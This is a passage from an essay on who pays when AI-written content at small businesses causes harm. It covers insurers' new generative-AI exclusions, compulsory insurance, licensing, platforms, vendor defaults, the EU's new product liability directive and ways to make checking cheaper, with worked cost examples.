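*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use to keep their customers careful, including deductibles, inspections, safety codes and the refusal of claims. Insurers sometimes reduce harm this way, but critics have also documented insurers who encouraged box-ticking. Trout finds that insurers have much less potential to reduce harm from product accidents and small risks, because market pressure already encourages care there. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so this finding runs partly against the author's commercial interest.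 The reasoning is weaker where the victims aren't customers. The people who lined O'Connell Street for a nonexistent parade had bought nothing from the website, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere.

### The generative AI exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for some AI losses because the policies didn't exclude them. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers are now limiting this coverage because a single AI fault can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and because they have few past losses from which to set a price.

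The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

| Form | What it removes if the claim arises out of generative AI |
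|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copying in adverts. If the first form is attached to its policy, the kayak company's insurer could refuse to pay for the family's accident. Even a small amount of AI use may be enough for an insurer to refuse a claim. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that if a builder uses AI for one estimate, the insurer could exclude a later claim on that project. Courts have not yet settled how broadly "arising out of" applies.

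The exclusion applies whether or not a person reviewed the AI's work, so careful companies lose their cover too. It could still encourage review at a company with plenty of money. A company with $300,000 whose insurer used to pay for accidents now faces the full $2,000 expected loss, so it has a reason to spend $1,000 on checking. The company with $10,000 faces an expected loss of only $100, and the injured family can no longer collect the other $190,000 from an insurer.

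These forms matter less for many of the errors that have made the news, because general liability insurance usually doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a wasted drive to Weldborough or an overpriced flight. Businesses insure against those losses through professional cover, often called errors and omissions insurance, and some insurers are restricting that too. W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies in 2025. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims over a failure to identify AI content that came from someone else. A newspaper that bought a supplement without knowing a chatbot had written part of it could therefore lose cover for a resulting claim.

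Nobody seems to know how many policies contain an exclusion. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. About 97% of the records were for types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, names Chubb, Travelers and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April. The filings don't establish what that headline claims, because a filing only allows an insurer to use a form, which it may then attach to every policy it sells or to none. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

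Some insurers may be reluctant to exclude AI, because a policy that does so is less attractive to customers who use it every day. Many policies still don't specify whether AI is covered. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this can also lead to a disputed claim, so an owner who wants to know whether she is covered should ask her broker in writing.

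Replacement cover is only starting to appear. In March 2026 the insurer HSB announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that covers injury, property damage and advertising injury, including claims over AI-written blogs and adverts (Musselwhite, 2026, *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*). At launch it still needed regulators' approval, and businesses could get it only through HSB's partner insurers (Coverager, *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*). In August, Rosanes reported that no product from state-regulated insurers filled the gap.

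### Should cover be compulsory?

Many places require drivers to carry insurance, partly because few drivers could pay for a serious injury themselves. A similar rule for businesses that publish AI output would give victims an insurer to claim from and make the kayak company pay for the risk it creates. If the guides bring in $500 a year and the insurance costs $2,000, the company will stop publishing them, as it should.

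Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds two objections to compulsory insurance. It gives companies less reason to be careful if insurers can't observe how careful they are, and it can keep out people who ought to be in business. Suppose a new company has only $1,000 in April, but its guides would earn $5,000 over the summer. It should operate, because the $5,000 exceeds the $2,000 of expected harm, but it can't pay the premium before it has earned anything. Paying in instalments would help if the insurer allowed it.

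The state could instead require a business to own a minimum amount before it publishes. The owner would then have money at risk and no insurer to absorb the loss. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care, though it excludes every business below the minimum, including careful ones. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change the model so that people control the size of the harm instead of its probability. They find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity can then be the best policy. A publisher has some control over the size of the harm, because a mistake can hurt fewer people in a guide with 40 readers than in one with 40,000. Even so, requiring a minimum bank balance to write a blog would drastically restrict speech.

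Compulsory insurance makes more sense for a few dangerous activities than for AI use in general. If it applied to every AI-written advert, florists would have to insure against trivial errors at a time when insurers are withdrawing from the market. An insurance requirement for companies that run guided river trips could include the safety information they publish, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

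### Licences put future income at stake

The threat of losing a licence can deter someone with no savings, because she would lose future income. Suppose a river guide needs a licence, earns $60,000 a year with it and could earn $30,000 in another job. Losing the licence for five years would cost her $150,000. A 1% chance of an accident that loses her the licence is therefore an expected loss of $1,500, enough to justify a $1,000 review. If the regulator learned of only half the accidents, the expected loss would fall to $750 and she would skip the review.

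Lawyers work under this threat, but the recent fall in recorded cases of invented citations may be due more to better AI tools. Licensing also requires honest lawyers to pay fees, complete training and study for years, and most of this has nothing to do with AI.

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber argues that existing law is badly suited to professionals who use consumer chatbots on their own. The EU AI Act concentrates on institutions, and Haber says professional liability rules presume intentional misconduct. Haber's argument seems too strong for court filings, where judges have fined lawyers for carelessness. It applies better to consultants who put false references in clients' reports, because they often have no licence to lose and no opponent checking their sources.

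Nobody needs a licence to write an advert, run a listings site or publish a travel blog. A licence for publishing would let officials decide who may speak, and England gave up licensing its press in 1695. In most of these trades a mistake is also too minor to justify an examination and an annual fee. Governments do license some businesses that can injure people, such as the many companies in Britain that lead children on outdoor activities like kayaking. A regulator could ask those companies how they check their published safety advice, but it would have no such power over someone who only writes about kayaking.

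### Clients, ticket sellers and platforms

A small business may have nothing worth suing for and still depend on one large customer or one website for its income. Shavell's 1986 paper considers making connected businesses liable for the harm. This reduces risk if those businesses have assets at stake and can control what the small business does.

King Features met both conditions in the case of the invented summer reading list, since it had a wealthy parent company and decided whether to accept the freelancer's draft. Its contract could have required a source link for every book, person and quotation, and allowed it to withhold payment until the freelancer supplied them. A writer can find a link for each real book in about a minute, but would have to fake the links for ten imaginary ones, and an editor who opened a few would soon notice.

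The client should pay for that extra time. If a freelancer earns $15 for 500 words and providing the links takes half an hour, an unpaid requirement makes the person who can least afford it do the checking for free. The freelancer may also ask a chatbot for the links.

Ticket sellers can protect customers by paying organisers only after the event. If a ticket company had held the roughly £30,000 that families may have paid for the Willy Wonka event in Glasgow, it could have refunded them the same week. But honest organisers often need ticket money in advance to hire the hall. A seller could release half early to organisers with a good record and hold back more from a new company. Holding back money would probably have done little to improve the event's script, since no ticket company was likely to read it.

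Card companies already offer a cheap way to pursue small claims. A customer who didn't get what she paid for can ask her bank to reverse the payment without hiring a lawyer. In the UK, the card company is also liable for many credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000. A business with too many reversed payments may lose the ability to take cards, which can be a worse threat than a court judgment it couldn't pay. None of this helps people who were misled by a free page.

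For free pages, the most powerful intermediaries are search engines and advertising networks. The false Halloween listing in Dublin reached its readers through Google, and the site's income came partly from Google's adverts. Google could withhold that income from sites that repeatedly publish false events. But it couldn't easily check 1,400 articles on every small site, and automated penalties would sometimes punish honest publishers who have no one to appeal to. The law also gives Google little reason to try, because American law generally protects platforms from liability for other people's content, and EU law protects hosts that don't know they are storing something illegal.

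### How much can AI vendors do?

An AI company can reach thousands of small deployers with one change to its software. A website builder could save each AI-written page as a draft until someone other than its author approves it. A company that supplies shop chatbots could set them to answer only from documents the shop has uploaded, and to offer to connect the customer to a person when the documents don't contain an answer. These defaults would cost most small firms nothing, and a company with $10,000 would be as likely to keep them as a rich one.

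A one-person business has no second person to approve its pages, so it would have to turn the first setting off. Other businesses would turn it off because it is a nuisance, or approve pages without reading them. Vendors also compete on speed, and a tool that makes users wait may lose them to a faster one.

AI legal services' terms of service mostly shift responsibility to users. Amir and colleagues found that many of these services limit their liability by contract and describe what they sell as "legal information" or "self-help", even though it works as advice. Such terms may state the risk accurately, but few people who can't afford a lawyer can judge what rights they have given up.

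#### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Under such rules, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). It treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. Manufacturers can't use their terms of service to escape this liability.

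It covers property damage, data loss and injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes purely financial losses, damage to the defective product itself, property used only for work, and data used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, whose sellers are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. These exclusions leave out most of the losses in the known incidents.

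| What happens, supposing it happens in the EU | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A driver wastes petrol looking for a hot spring that doesn't exist | No |
| A passenger overpays because of a chatbot's wrong answer about fares | No |
| A court fines someone for citing invented cases | No |
| A kayaker breaks a leg after an AI navigation app sends her over a weir | Possibly, if the app was defective |
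| A kayaker breaks a leg after reading the same route in an AI-written guide | Doubtful |

The last answer is doubtful because information isn't a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper's tip for treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The newspaper told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a severe skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. An AI-written river guide looks much like that newspaper column. It is harder to say whether a chatbot's reply is information or the working of a defective program, and courts haven't yet decided this under the new rules.

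The EU's new product liability directive creates new liability for a small firm that sells an AI tool under its own name, but not for one that only uses a chatbot to write its pages. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that small businesses that build software should worry more about this directive than about the AI Act. Faulty updates and missing security updates can make the maker liable, and the old €500 threshold for property claims is gone. An EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law puts it into effect, and five days before the deadline for doing so, Austria's government still hadn't put its implementing law before parliament.

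The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to help people prove that AI had harmed them through someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament wanted AI liability rules back, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

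In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, and found that victims could struggle to prove what had gone wrong inside the system. A claim against a small publisher over a false sentence is simpler in this respect, because the sentence is on the page and the claimant can show it is false without examining the model. The difficulty is collecting damages from a publisher with little money.

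### Making the check cheaper

On financial grounds alone, the kayak company would review its guides only if the review cost less than $100. A free tool that halved the cost to $500 wouldn't change that, though it might persuade an owner who already felt uneasy about the risk.

Sharing the work can reduce the cost much further. Suppose a regional tourist board pays an experienced paddler $3,000 to check descriptions of 30 rivers and lets 20 small companies copy them for free. If each company would otherwise cause $2,000 of expected harm a year, the board prevents up to $40,000 of expected harm a year for $3,000 plus the cost of keeping the descriptions current. The companies can still use AI to shorten or translate the text, but they then need to quickly check each new version against the original. A gardening association could do the same with a vet's list of plants that are safe for cats.

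This works for facts that many businesses need, but less well for facts specific to one business, such as a café's opening hours or a firm's refund policy. For those, a template could help, such as a one-page checklist or a standard contract clause setting out who looks up names and prices. Free lookup services already do part of the checking for court cases.

Support costs careful firms almost nothing, but it reaches only owners who look for it. Some of the British businesses that left their AI unsupervised said they saw no need to check it, so they might not read a free checklist. A tourist board could reach such owners by giving a free listing on its website only to companies that use the checked descriptions, since owners who don't care about accuracy may still want bookings.

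### Do heavier duties protect large firms?

Fixed costs such as paperwork already burden small firms more than large ones, and compulsory insurance could add to that disadvantage. In its usual form, which Shavell describes in the 2005 paper, a business with enough assets of its own doesn't have to buy cover. Only poorer businesses have to pay a premium, and some will close and leave their customers to large firms.

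Requiring human review can also price out the people who most need cheap services. Amir and colleagues argue that mandatory human oversight would stop AI from helping people who can't afford a lawyer. Someone seeking a $50 refund might pay $10 for an AI adviser, but would give up if a lawyer's review raised the price to $200. Even mediocre unreviewed advice might leave that person better off than no advice.

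Whether the claim makes sense for Joe depends on what a mistake would cost him. If the AI gives him a 60% chance of winning $50, his expected gain after the $10 fee is $20. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man without a lawyer to pay $10,000 after he filed a brief full of invented cases. A 1% chance of such an order would cost Joe $100 on average, turning his expected gain into an $80 loss. The claim makes sense only if the risk is below 0.2%, and he has no way of knowing whether it is. Amir and colleagues want insurance to cover such losses, so that each user pays a small amount and a few users aren't ruined.

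A company can also keep its prices low by leaving others to pay for the harm it causes. The kayak company that skips its review saves $1,000 a year and exposes its customers to $2,000 of expected harm, nearly all of which it will never pay for. A competitor on the same river that pays for a review has to charge more or earn less. A duty that applied to both companies would protect the careful one, which may be just as small, from being undercut.
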